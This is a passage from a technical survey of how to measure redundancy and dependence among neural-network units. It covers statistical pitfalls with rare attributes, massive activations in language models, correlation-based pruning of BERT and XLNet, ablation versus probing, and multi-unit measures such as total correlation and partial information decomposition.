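The approximation works well for a table with four equal cells but is poor when attributes are rare. If two independent attributes are each on for 10 of 10,000 inputs, the expected number of inputs with both is 0.01. In 99% of samples there are none, and the estimated mutual information is a fiftieth of the correction, 1/(2N), so subtracting the correction makes the estimate negative. In the other 1%, a single input with both attributes raises phi to 0.10. Pearson's chi-square statistic, which is N × φ², is then 98. The chi-square distribution gives a value that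 large a probability below 10⁻²², but the real probability is about 1%. The G-test is more accurate here, with a nominal probability of 0.6%.

Averaged over these samples, the bias is about a tenth of what the formula predicts. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) adjusts the degrees of freedom when some combinations of values never occur in the data. For a single pair, Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by using the two base rates to calculate how probable each joint count would be if the attributes were independent.

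### Eight million pairs

Suppose a network has 4,096 independent units, each with a base rate of 0.01, measured on 100,000 inputs. The units form about 8.4 million pairs. The two units in a pair are expected to be on together for about 10 inputs, and the probability that they never are is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. About 380 pairs would therefore never occur together by chance alone. A researcher looking for units that exclude each other would find these hundreds of pairs, each with a Cole's coefficient of −1, even though all the units are independent.

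Chance is less likely to produce false duplicates. The pair with the greatest overlap would be on together for about 30 inputs, three times the expected number, but its phi would be only about 0.02. With this much data, weak correlations and claims of exclusion need a significance test, but a phi of 0.9 hardly does.

Testing every pair at the usual 5% level would flag about 420,000 of these independent pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so each pair needs a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. None of the 380 would pass an exact test at that level. With these base rates, a pair that never occurs together could pass only once the sample reached about 190,000 inputs. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported pairs that are false positives.

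A permutation test uses the data to estimate how large phi can get by chance. The researcher shuffles each unit's on-off values across the inputs, which preserves its base rate but breaks any link with other units, and then recalculates phi for every pair. Testing each pair separately would take about 170 million shuffles to reach a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹, because the smallest probability the test can give is about one divided by the number of shuffles. Recording only the largest phi in each shuffle takes much less computation. After 1,000 shuffles, a pair is significant at the 5% level, allowing for all the comparisons, if its original phi is higher than the largest phi in 95% of the shuffles.

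### Tokens from the same document

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent samples, but tokens from the same text are not independent. An article about birds, for example, contains hundreds of tokens on one subject and in one style, so a unit that responds to the subject may be on for many of them.

The loss of information can be large. Suppose a sample has 100,000 tokens, 500 from each of 200 articles, and for each of two independent units, the on-off values at any two tokens of the same article have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of phi is then 1 + 499 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6, times what it would be for independent tokens. The sample is equivalent to about 17,000 independent tokens, and a test at the 5% level that treats all 100,000 as independent would flag about 42% of independent pairs as dependent. In the extreme case, where each unit is on or off for whole articles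 at a time, the sample is equivalent to only 200 independent tokens.

The researcher can solve this in a permutation test by keeping each unit's sequence intact and shifting it by a random distance relative to the others. Shuffling individual tokens would break up the articles and so make chance correlations look smaller than they are. For confidence intervals, the researcher can resample whole documents. Delisle and Tan do this for their ranking of latents, resampling 75 articles with replacement 1,000 times rather than resampling the roughly 33,000 tokens in them.

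### A few very large activations

Collecting more data does not remove a correlation that comes from a cause shared by many units. For example, two units might vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except on 1% of inputs, where both are near 100. Their correlation before thresholding is 0.99. Phi is 0.01 if both cuts are at zero, and 1 if both are at the top 1%. Leaving out those inputs brings all three values close to zero.

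Language models have activations like this, which researchers call massive activations. They are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan studied them in ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. In untrained copies of one of the models, Pythia-160M, the share never exceeded about 5% in any layer, so the effect develops during training.

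They also recalculated the share after leaving out certain tokens:

| Share of variance along the first principal component | All tokens | Without the first token | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

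Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but barely changes Pythia or Qwen. Filtering activations by size instead may work in such cases. In an early layer of another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of activations whose overall size was more than 20 times the median reduced the share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

Delisle and Tan mainly studied how this affects sparse autoencoders. They trained several on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They ranked each autoencoder's latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them, then checked whether the top 50 had a close match in another run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They propose that an autoencoder can rebuild one dominant direction from many different combinations of latents, so each run settles on a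 different combination.

The evidence for this is good. Removing the first principal component, the suspected cause, from the activations before training raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Reconstruction measures had hidden the problem. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

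These results concern variance and the matching of latents between runs, but they also affect pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of the latents that rebuild the dominant direction were active almost only at the first token. A table of pairs would probably show many of the 1,891 pairs among them as near-duplicates, even though they share only a position in the text.

The network needs the dominant direction. Replacing each activation's component along it with the average value raised the prediction error of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token. The researcher should therefore remove it only from the comparison. The problem also varies by layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents had a match without any correction. Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, the first principal component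 accounted for 96.2% of the variance.

Some effects of position remain after the first principal component is removed. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan could still predict the logarithm of a token's position from the remaining activations with an R² of 0.93. Two units that both tend to be active early in a text will correlate even if they are independent at any given position. Comparing them separately at early and late positions would reveal this.

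### Ranking the pairs

P-values are a poor way to rank pairs because they depend on the number of inputs as well as the strength of the relationship. Steck adds that strong dependence pushes p-values so close to zero that rounding errors distort their order. With 100,000 inputs, software that computes p-values by subtracting a cumulative probability from 1 in standard double precision returns exactly zero for any pair with a phi above about 0.026, so perfect duplicates tie with pairs that are almost unrelated.

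Raw mutual information also tends to rank pairs of units with more bins higher, even when the units are independent. With N = 1,000 inputs, two independent units with 16 bins each have an average estimate of about 0.11 nats, compared with 0.0005 for two binary ones. Subtracting the bias centers both estimates on zero, but the first still has 15 times the standard deviation of the second. Steck proposes ranking pairs by √(2N × I) − √d, where d = (r − 1)(s − 1) is the degrees of freedom for units with r and s bins. This score puts weak dependence on roughly the same scale for any number of bins, and in large samples it ranks strong dependence by mutual information. For binary attributes measured on the same inputs, d is 1 for every pair unless some combinations are missing, so the ranking is the same as for mutual information.

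Whatever the measure, the pairs at the top of a long list tend to have estimates inflated by chance. Recalculating phi on documents not used in the ranking corrects for this. The top pair among the 4,096 independent units would fall from a phi of 0.02 to about zero, while a pair of true duplicates would stay near 1.

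## From correlated units to removable units

Two units whose phi stays near 1 on new documents are probably duplicates, but a duplicate is not always removable. Researchers have still treated correlated units as removable, and how justified this is depends largely on what they compared the reduced network with.

### Clustering the units of BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues used correlation to estimate how many units they could remove from BERT and XLNet, a similar language model. They recorded every unit's activation on the same words and calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of units, about 50 million pairs per model. They turned each correlation r into a distance, 1 − |r|, which is zero both for identical units and for exact opposites.

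Dalvi and colleagues then grouped the units by average-linkage clustering. This method starts with every unit in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until the smallest average distance exceeds a chosen threshold. They kept one random unit from each cluster and discarded the others.

To find out what the discarded units had contributed, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. Four of their eleven tasks label single words, for example with a part of speech, and seven concern whole sentences, for example whether a review is positive. If a probe trained on the reduced set was about as accurate as one trained on all the units, they counted the discarded units as redundant. Averaging their results over all eleven tasks gives:

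| Distance threshold | Average absolute correlation needed to merge | BERT units removed | BERT accuracy | XLNet units removed | XLNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 0% | 88.3% | 0% | 87.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 19% | 88.3% | 15% | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 51% | 88.3% | 48% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 88.2% | 69% | 88.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 85% | 88.2% | 85% | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 89% | 86.7% | 89% | 87.3% |

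Accuracy holds up until the threshold passes 0.7, and Dalvi and colleagues concluded from this that 85% of the units in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet are redundant. These figures are not comparable because XLNet's is an average over only the four word-level tasks, while BERT's covers all eleven tasks. Both models come to 92% on the word-level tasks and 85% over all eleven. The percentages differ between word-level and sentence-level tasks because the sentence-level probes used separately fine-tuned copies of the models, in which the units formed more clusters.

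The larger problem is the threshold of 0.7, which lets two clusters merge when the average absolute correlation between their members is only 0.3. A unit that correlates with another at 0.3 predicts just 9% of its variance, so it is far from a duplicate. Average linkage doesn't guarantee even this much correlation for every pair. Suppose unit A correlates with B at 0.7 and with C at 0.65, while B and C are uncorrelated. A and B merge first. The average distance from C to A and B is (0.35 + 1)/2, or 0.675, so C joins the cluster too. If the random draw keeps B, the reduced set may contain no unit that resembles C.

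The first rows of the table are a better guide to duplicates. Clustering units with an average correlation of at least 0.9 removes 19% of the units in BERT and 15% of those in XLNet.

### Clusters that may be single coordinates

The number of clusters suggests an explanation for the 92%. On the word-level tasks, a threshold of 0.7 leaves about 790 units in BERT and 830 in XLNet, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves about 760 and 770. These counts are all close to 768, the number of units in a single layer. Both models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so a coordinate tends to keep part of its value from one layer to the next. Many clusters may therefore consist of one coordinate across all 13 layers, and keeping one unit in 13 would remove 92.3% of the units.

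This is an inference from the counts, and comparing the positions of the units within each cluster would test it. Dalvi and colleagues also found that at a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained units from only one layer or from adjacent layers, which fits this inference.

If the inference is right, most units within any one layer correlate only weakly with each other, since otherwise the count would have dropped well below 768. The redundancy would also be of little use for shrinking the model. A coordinate in layer 8 resembles the same coordinate in layer 7 because layer 7 passed it on, and deleting it from layer 7 would remove what layer 8 builds on. Clusters of this kind would not support Dalvi and colleagues' suggestion that making layers narrower might shrink a model more effectively than removing whole layers.

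### Why the control is a random subset

Stable accuracy after clustering supports the clustering only if some simpler way of discarding the same number of units does worse. A probe given 1,488 units, the average for BERT at a threshold of 0.7, might do well however they were selected. The obvious control is to draw 1,488 units at random, train the same probe on them, and repeat this several times to see how much the accuracy varies. Dalvi and colleagues compare the reduced set only with the full set, so their test cannot separate the effect of removing correlated units from that of removing the same number of units at random.

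Their results from probes trained on one layer at a time serve as a rough substitute. BERT's last layer, which can be chosen without calculating any correlations, has 768 units and averages 87.9% over the eleven tasks. That is almost as high as the 88.2% for about twice as many units chosen by clustering.

Units chosen by clustering can do far worse than a similar number of units from the last layer. With a threshold of 0.9, clustering left 798 units for a task called MNLI, in which the probe decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The probe was 53.2% accurate with these units and 82.0% accurate with the 768 units of the last layer. This is probably because keeping one unit per cluster keeps many units from early layers. On sentence-level tasks such as MNLI, the probes use only the activations at a single special token, which in early layers contain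 little information about the rest of the text. The lowest layer scores 31.8% on MNLI, no better than guessing among three answers.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random subsets of units in image models, using only the layer just before the output. For each model, they picked a fraction of that layer's units at random, trained a linear probe on those units for a new classification task, and repeated this for five random picks. With 20% of the layer's units in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the probe came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy hardly varied between picks. They call this diffused redundancy because the information is spread so widely that almost any large enough subset supports an accurate probe.

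They measure it as the largest share of units that a researcher can discard at random while keeping a given fraction of the full layer's accuracy. These are the shares that still leave 90% of it:

| Model | Units in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
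| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The same layer of ResNet50 is 90% redundant for recognizing pets and 20% redundant for recognizing flowers. A layer's percentage of "redundant units" therefore has little meaning without a specified task and tolerance.

Redundancy also depends on the layer's width. When the penultimate layer of ResNet50 has only eight units, the probe needs more than 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that diffused redundancy arises naturally from wide layers.

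### Redundancy without correlated pairs

A random subset of units can preserve a signal even if no two units are strongly correlated. Suppose that each of 2,048 units contains the same faint signal plus independent noise, so that any two of them correlate at 0.04. The average of all the units correlates with the signal at 0.99, and the average of a random 410 correlates with it at 0.97. Removing four-fifths of the units therefore lowers the correlation by only about 0.02, yet clustering at a threshold of 0.7 would not merge any pair.

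Nanda and colleagues found evidence of something similar in real networks when they compared random units with principal components. The first k principal components capture at least as much variance as any other k directions. Once k was above about 20% of the layer, a probe trained on k random units did nearly as well as one trained on the first k components. So the activations vary mainly along relatively few directions, and each direction involves many units. But random mixtures of the units did clearly worse than the same number of random units, so the coordinates that training produces are not interchangeable with arbitrary ones.

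Nanda and colleagues also tested whether training could change how many units a probe can lose. They trained eight versions of ResNet50 with different strengths of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and one with DeCov, which penalizes covariance between units. Dropout and DeCov made almost no difference. A penalty that removes strong correlations could easily leave correlations as faint as 0.04. But they tried DeCov at only one strength, so a much heavier penalty might have had an effect.

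Reducing the whole matrix to one number does not solve this problem. Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, fit a linear layer that mixes a representation's units and treat its off-diagonal entries as measures of dependence between pairs. Their redundancy index is the distance between the distribution of these entries and a normal distribution. Across many small networks, a low index was associated with higher accuracy or lower reconstruction error. But their algorithm first centers the entries on their median and divides them by their spread, so making every coupling ten times as strong would leave the index unchanged. The index detects an irregular pattern of couplings, and comparing it between networks does not show which units can be removed from a particular network.

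The clustering result still shows that a small fraction of the units in BERT or XLNet is enough for a probe on these tasks, and that a minority of the units are close to duplicates. It does not establish that the other units are redundant because they correlate with those that remain. Nanda and colleagues' results come from single layers of image models, so they do not prove that random units would do as well in BERT, but they show that a comparison with random units is needed.

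Stable accuracy can also hide lost information. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT's probe rose from 95.7% accuracy with all 9,984 units to 96.2% with 792. Discarding units made the probe easier to train, which could have offset a loss of information. Averaging over classes can hide losses too. Nanda and colleagues found that when accuracy fell, the loss was concentrated in a few classes, so a unit may have little effect on average accuracy but matter a great deal for recognizing one kind of flower.

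### Probes and ablations answer different questions

A probe trained after units are removed can learn to recover the missing information from the remaining units, if they also carry it. The network's next layer cannot, because its weights were learned with every unit present. Removing units without retraining the network is called ablation. It tests whether the network still works without those units, whereas a retrained probe tests whether the remaining units contain enough information for a task.

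Whether a perfect duplicate can be removed without changing the result can depend on whether the outgoing weights are adjusted. In the earlier example with weights of 51 and −50, ablating either duplicate without changing the other's weight badly distorts the result. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that one duplicate can always replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted. Giving the remaining unit the sum of the two weights, here 1, restores the original result exactly.

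Ablation can thus make a duplicate unit look necessary, and a probe can make units look unnecessary even when the network relies on them. The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. A unit that always outputs 5 carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero still changes the activations downstream. Replacing it with its average value, which is also 5, changes nothing. Amjad and colleagues mostly set units to zero and found that in a few cases their networks performed slightly better with the average.

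### Removing units in order of information

When removing a single unit has little effect, other units may be compensating. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed units cumulatively. They trained small, fully connected image classifiers, with 50 networks per setting on handwritten digits, 50 on pictures of clothing, and 35 on CIFAR-10. They reduced each unit to a binary attribute and ranked the units by entropy, by mutual information with the class, and by how well a unit singles out one class. Then they set more and more units to zero in ranked order, without retraining, and compared the errors with those from removing units in random order.

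Ranking all the units of a digit network together and removing the least informative first did more harm than removing units at random. The difference was severe when the network had been trained with dropout. Units in the first hidden layer had less information about the class than those in the second, so removing units in this order eliminated almost all of the first layer, which the second layer depends on. The result therefore doesn't show that informative units are unimportant.

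Within a single layer, the result usually reversed. In networks with the common ReLU activation function, removing the most informative units did the most damage, and removing the least informative units did less damage than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues identify this reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. They conclude that researchers should not compare these quantities across layers. The pattern was less clear in networks with sigmoid activation functions or batch normalization, a method that rescales activations during training.

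The CIFAR-10 networks contained two kinds of removable units. In a hidden layer of 250 units, only about 70 were active, and removing them left the network unable to classify. Removing the other 180 had almost no effect because they were idle, not because they duplicated other units. In the next layer, which had 500 units, about 100 of the 250 highest-ranked were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 units to destroy it. Different sets of units in this layer could support the same performance without retraining.

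A ranking by information about the class cannot find such overlap by itself, because it gives two duplicates the same high score. The same limit applies to *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of larger networks. It measured the mutual information between each channel and the class label in three convolutional networks trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training concentrated this information in a small share of the channels, especially in deep layers.

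They then removed the highest-ranked channels in a layer until the removed channels accounted for 30%, 50% or 70% of the layer's summed information. As controls, they removed the same number of random or bottom-ranked channels. In one version they also rescaled the remaining activations, to address the objection that accuracy falls only because the total signal is weaker. They report that the high-information channels are necessary for accuracy.

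Here, "necessary" applies to groups of channels. Adding up the channels' information double-counts whatever two channels share. If both rank near the top, the experiment removes them together, and a drop in accuracy then shows that the network needed at least one of them. To test whether it needed both, a researcher would have to remove one and keep the other.

### Replacing a channel with its peers

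Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, using three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, each trained five times on CIFAR-100. To measure how much each channel overlaps with the others in its layer, they converted each correlation r into −½ ln(1 − r²) nats, the mutual information of two normally distributed variables with that correlation, and averaged the results. They calculated each channel's information about the task with the same formula, using its correlation with the margin by which the network scores the correct class above the others.

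Safaai and colleagues also calculated a form of task-relative redundancy, which for two channels is the smaller of the amounts of information each carries about the task on its own. Across channels, this measure was almost uncorrelated with peer overlap (a correlation of about 0.05). This is partly because the formula does not use the correlation between the channels, so two identical channels receive the same score as two unrelated channels that are equally informative.

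They then removed 2,720 sampled channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured the increase in the network's loss. When the increase was noticeable, they replaced the missing channel with a reconstruction, calculated as a weighted sum of eight other channels in the same layer. The reconstruction lowered the loss in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the increase.

This is the most direct evidence so far that correlated units can substitute for one another. Because it comes from groups of eight substitutes, it supports redundancy in Casper and colleagues' sense, where a weighted sum of other units reproduces the missing one, better than it supports duplication in pairs. Even with all eight, about a third of the damage typically remained, and in roughly one case in six the substitutes did not help at all.

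The better the peers could reconstruct a channel, the more of the damage they also tended to repair. The rank correlation between reconstruction and repair was 0.42, compared with 0.22 between the channel's information about the task and repair. Among channels with similar information about the task, the correlation between reconstruction and repair fell to 0.22, while the strength of the channel's own signal predicted almost nothing. These correlations are modest, so someone who used them to select channels for removal would often choose wrongly. Averages also can't show when two correlated units are jointly indispensable, which can happen if the task depends on the inputs where they differ.

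Pruning many channels at once gave similar results, with one important exception. Safaai and colleagues compared scores based on signal strength and peer overlap with scores based on information about the task, using pruned networks that required the same amount of computation. The best score of the first kind retained more accuracy in all three networks, by 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points on average over the range of pruning. Because these scores can include signal strength, the advantage can't be attributed to peer overlap alone. The exception was VGG-16, where ranking channels by weight size alone beat the best score of the first kind by 9.7 points.

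The kind of overlap also changed with depth. In early layers, a single similar channel could often account for a channel's activations. In deeper layers, it took a group of channels to do this, and such groups are hard to detect from a table of pairwise comparisons.

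## Dependence that pairs of units cannot show

A table of pairs can completely miss dependence that involves three or more units. It can also count the same dependence several times.

### Exclusive-or and copies

Suppose that units A and B are independent and each is on for half of the inputs, like two fair coin flips. Unit C is on exactly when A and B differ, which makes it their exclusive-or. Only four patterns occur, all equally often:

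| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

C is on in half of the patterns with A on and in half of those with A off, so A and C are independent. The same is true of the other pairs, so phi and mutual information are zero for every pair. Yet any two of the units determine the third. Casper and colleagues' weighted-sum definition of redundancy does not cover this dependence either, because a unit that correlates with neither A nor B cannot be a weighted sum of them.

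Total correlation does detect it. This is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC = H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(A, B, C).

Each of the three units has an entropy of 1 bit, and their four equally common patterns have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For two units, total correlation equals mutual information. For any number of units, it is zero only if they are mutually independent.

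If the three units are instead copies of one fair bit, each pair shares 1 bit, and the pairwise values add up to 3 bits. But only two patterns occur, so the joint entropy is 1 bit and the total correlation is 2 bits. We can also get the total correlation by adding the units one at a time and measuring how much the earlier ones reduce the uncertainty about each new one. The second copy adds 1 bit of dependence and the third adds another. The pairwise sum is larger because it counts the third copy's bit twice, once for each earlier copy. With ten copies, the pairwise sum is 45 bits and the total correlation is 9 bits.

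Total correlation measures the amount of dependence but not its kind. Two identical units and an unrelated third have a total correlation of 1 bit, the same as the exclusive-or. Estimating total correlation also takes many inputs, because n binary units have 2ⁿ possible patterns. For independent units and N inputs, the plug-in estimate is too high by about (2ⁿ − n − 1)/(2N) nats, if N is large enough for every pattern to occur several times. With 100,000 inputs, this bias is 0.005 nats for 10 units and 0.16 nats for 15. With more units, the approximation soon stops being valid.

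### When the "redundant" unit matters

A high correlation can also be misleading. The accurate wing and beak units from the 100 photographs, for example, have a phi of 0.8. The target here is the attribute that replaced the beak label in the discussion of Barlow's hypothesis. It is on for the ten "odd" photographs, which show wings or a beak but not both, and its entropy is 0.47 bits.

As before, this attribute has no mutual information with wings, and by symmetry it has none with beaks. But the two units together determine it, so they provide all 0.47 bits.

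The distance between these units on Dalvi and colleagues' scale is 0.2. Clustering at a threshold of 0.3 would merge them and discard one, and the remaining unit would give no information about which photographs are odd. Phi is high because the units usually agree, but this target depends entirely on the cases where they disagree.

A simple measure of task-relative redundancy takes the target into account. It adds up the information that each unit gives about the target T on its own, then subtracts the information they give together:

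I(A; T) + I(B; T) − I(A, B; T).

For the odd photographs, this difference is 0 + 0 − 0.47 = −0.47 bits. If the target is whether the photograph shows a bird, each unit gives 0.76 bits alone and the two give 0.99 bits together, so the difference is +0.52 bits. The same two units, with the same phi, are therefore redundant when the target is birds but synergistic when it is odd photographs.

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues give an equivalent form, with the sign reversed, in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*. The difference equals the total correlation of the units minus their average total correlation among inputs with the same target value. Wings and beak share 0.53 bits overall. They always have opposite values in the odd photographs and the same value in the rest, so they share 1 bit within each group, and the difference is again 0.53 − 1 =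 −0.47 bits.

### Shared, unique and synergistic information

In the simple difference, the information that two units share offsets the information that only the pair provides. In the bird example, either unit alone rules out most photographs that do not show birds, so the units share that information. But the wings unit cannot distinguish birds from aeroplanes, and the beak unit cannot distinguish birds from close-ups of birds' heads. Distinguishing birds from both requires both units.

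Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, divides the information about a target into four parts: what the units share, what is unique to A, what is unique to B, and what is synergistic, meaning available only from both together. The parts must satisfy

I(A; T) = shared + unique to A,

I(B; T) = shared + unique to B,

I(A, B; T) = shared + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

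Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves shared minus synergistic information. A difference of zero can therefore mean that the units have neither kind or equal amounts of both. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for using a decomposition. With Williams and Beer's definition of shared information, the bird example has 0.76 bits of shared and 0.23 bits of synergistic information.

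These are three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts, and researchers disagree about how. Williams and Beer start from the shared part, which is the minimum they used to define task-relative redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) start from the unique part. They consider every joint distribution that preserves each unit's own relationship with the target, and take the smallest amount of information about the target that A adds to B in any of them. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses their definition. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses a third definition, shared exclusions, which measures how much a person would learn about the target from being told that A has its observed value or B does.

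The results, in bits, for two independent fair units are:

| Target | Definition | Shared | Unique to each unit | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values of both units | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The values of both units | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The values of both units | Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Their exclusive-or | Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
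| Their exclusive-or | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Their exclusive-or | Shared exclusions | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

For the first target, Williams and Beer's definition counts 1 bit as shared even though the units are independent, because it compares amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. The shared-exclusions measure can produce negative values. For example, when both units are off, their exclusive-or is off too. Someone who learns only that "A is off or B is off" has three equally likely patterns left, and the exclusive-or is off in one of them. The probability of the right answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of 0.58 bits.

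More data cannot settle this disagreement, because all three definitions fit the same joint frequencies. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that many definitions agree in practice but some of the requirements behind them are incompatible. They advise choosing a definition to suit the problem. A researcher who calls a pair redundant or synergistic therefore has to report which definition they used, and it is worth checking whether another gives the same answer.

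The computation required also grows quickly with the number of units. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the decomposition has 7,579 parts for five units and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. They list four alternatives: computing only selected parts, using a reduced decomposition that grows linearly with the number of units, decomposing small subsets and combining the results, or computing a single number for the balance of redundancy and synergy.

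### Weak correlations in large groups of neurons

Neuroscientists have tested how much pairs reveal about larger groups. Chechik and colleagues played sounds based on bird calls to anesthetized cats and recorded 16 nerve cells in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay, and 19 in the primary auditory cortex, which comes later in the auditory pathway.

They first measured how much a single spike reveals about the preceding 50 milliseconds of sound, after sorting these segments into 32 types. The midbrain cells were more redundant than the cortical cells, but the redundancy became significant only in groups of more than ten cells, and measures based on pairs could not detect it. When they then measured how well the number of spikes identifies which sound was playing, the midbrain cells were already more redundant in pairs and triplets. Whether pairs were enough to detect the redundancy therefore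 depended on the information being measured, even for the same cells.

The study's results are limited because Chechik and colleagues did not record the cells simultaneously, so they had to assume that the cells respond independently to any given sound. This assumption makes estimation much easier, because it requires only each cell's own response to each sound instead of the frequencies of all 2ⁿ patterns. But it also sets the total correlation among inputs with the same target value to zero, which rules out a negative difference like that of the odd photographs. *A thesaurus for a neural population code*, a later study of neural responses, points out that weak pairwise correlations do not imply this kind of independence in large groups.

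Simultaneous recordings avoid the assumption. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander retina while showing it films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond windows and counted a cell as on if it fired in the window. Ten of the cells fired together several times a minute, while independent cells with the same base rates would do so about once in three weeks. A researcher who checked only pairs would probably have called the cells nearly independent, because 90 percent of the correlations between cells were between −0.02 and 0.1.

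Weak correlations can have a strong effect because there are so many pairs. When correlations are weak, total correlation is approximately the sum of mutual information over all pairs, so it grows with the square of the number of units, while the sum of the separate entropies grows only in proportion to that number. Schneidman and colleagues found this growth in groups of up to 15 cells, the largest for which an hour of data gave good direct estimates. If it continued, total correlation would equal the sum of the cells' separate entropies at about 200 cells. That extrapolation is doubtful because Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), who recorded up to 120 retinal cells for *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, found that the weak-interaction approximation already fails in groups of 10.

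Schneidman and colleagues then tested whether the pairwise correlations together explain the group's behavior. They built the maximum entropy model, the most random distribution of patterns that has the observed base rates and pairwise correlations. For 10 cells, it has 55 parameters instead of the 1,023 needed to describe every pattern. The model accounted for about 90% of the total correlation across 250 groups of 10 cells.

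In the retina, the pairwise correlations contained most of the dependence, but only when the researchers used all of them at once. Discarding every correlation below 0.1 would have lost most of that dependence. Any total correlation that the model does not account for is dependence that pairs cannot contain. The model accounts for all of the total correlation for the three copies, none of it for the exclusive-or, and 0.53 of 1 bit for the wings unit, the beak unit and the odd-photograph attribute.

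The figure of 90% may not hold for a whole layer of an artificial network. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, studied simulated neurons that fire when a normally distributed input exceeds a threshold. The inputs are correlated only in pairs. For five neurons with base rates and correlations of 0.1, pairwise correlations account for 98.7% of the total correlation of the binary outputs, but for very large groups the share falls to 57%.

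If activations have a joint normal distribution, their pairwise correlations describe all of their dependence, but thresholding them can produce binary attributes with dependence that no pairwise model captures. The problem mainly affects rare attributes, since Macke and colleagues found that the pairwise model stays close to the truth in large groups if base rates are near 0.5. The pairwise model is also hard to fit. For a layer of 768 units, it has 295,296 parameters, and fitting them exactly requires a sum over 2⁷⁶⁸ patterns, so researchers would have to approximate the sum by sampling.

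### Cheaper measures for a whole layer

Some measures summarize an entire layer with a manageable amount of computation, but they may still depend only on pairs of units. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) estimates redundancy from the variances of a layer's principal components. If a few components account for nearly all of the variance, the units use only a small part of the space available to them, and the paper calls the representation highly redundant. It fits a power law to the variances, ordered from largest to smallest, and uses the exponent as the measure. A more negative exponent means more redundancy.

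In an image autoencoder based on ResNet-18, the early and late layers were more redundant than the middle ones. Training with more dropout generally made the exponent more negative. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the exponent stayed above −1 in every layer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of slow decay. The fit uses only components 10 to 50, so the single dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in language models should have little direct effect on the exponent.

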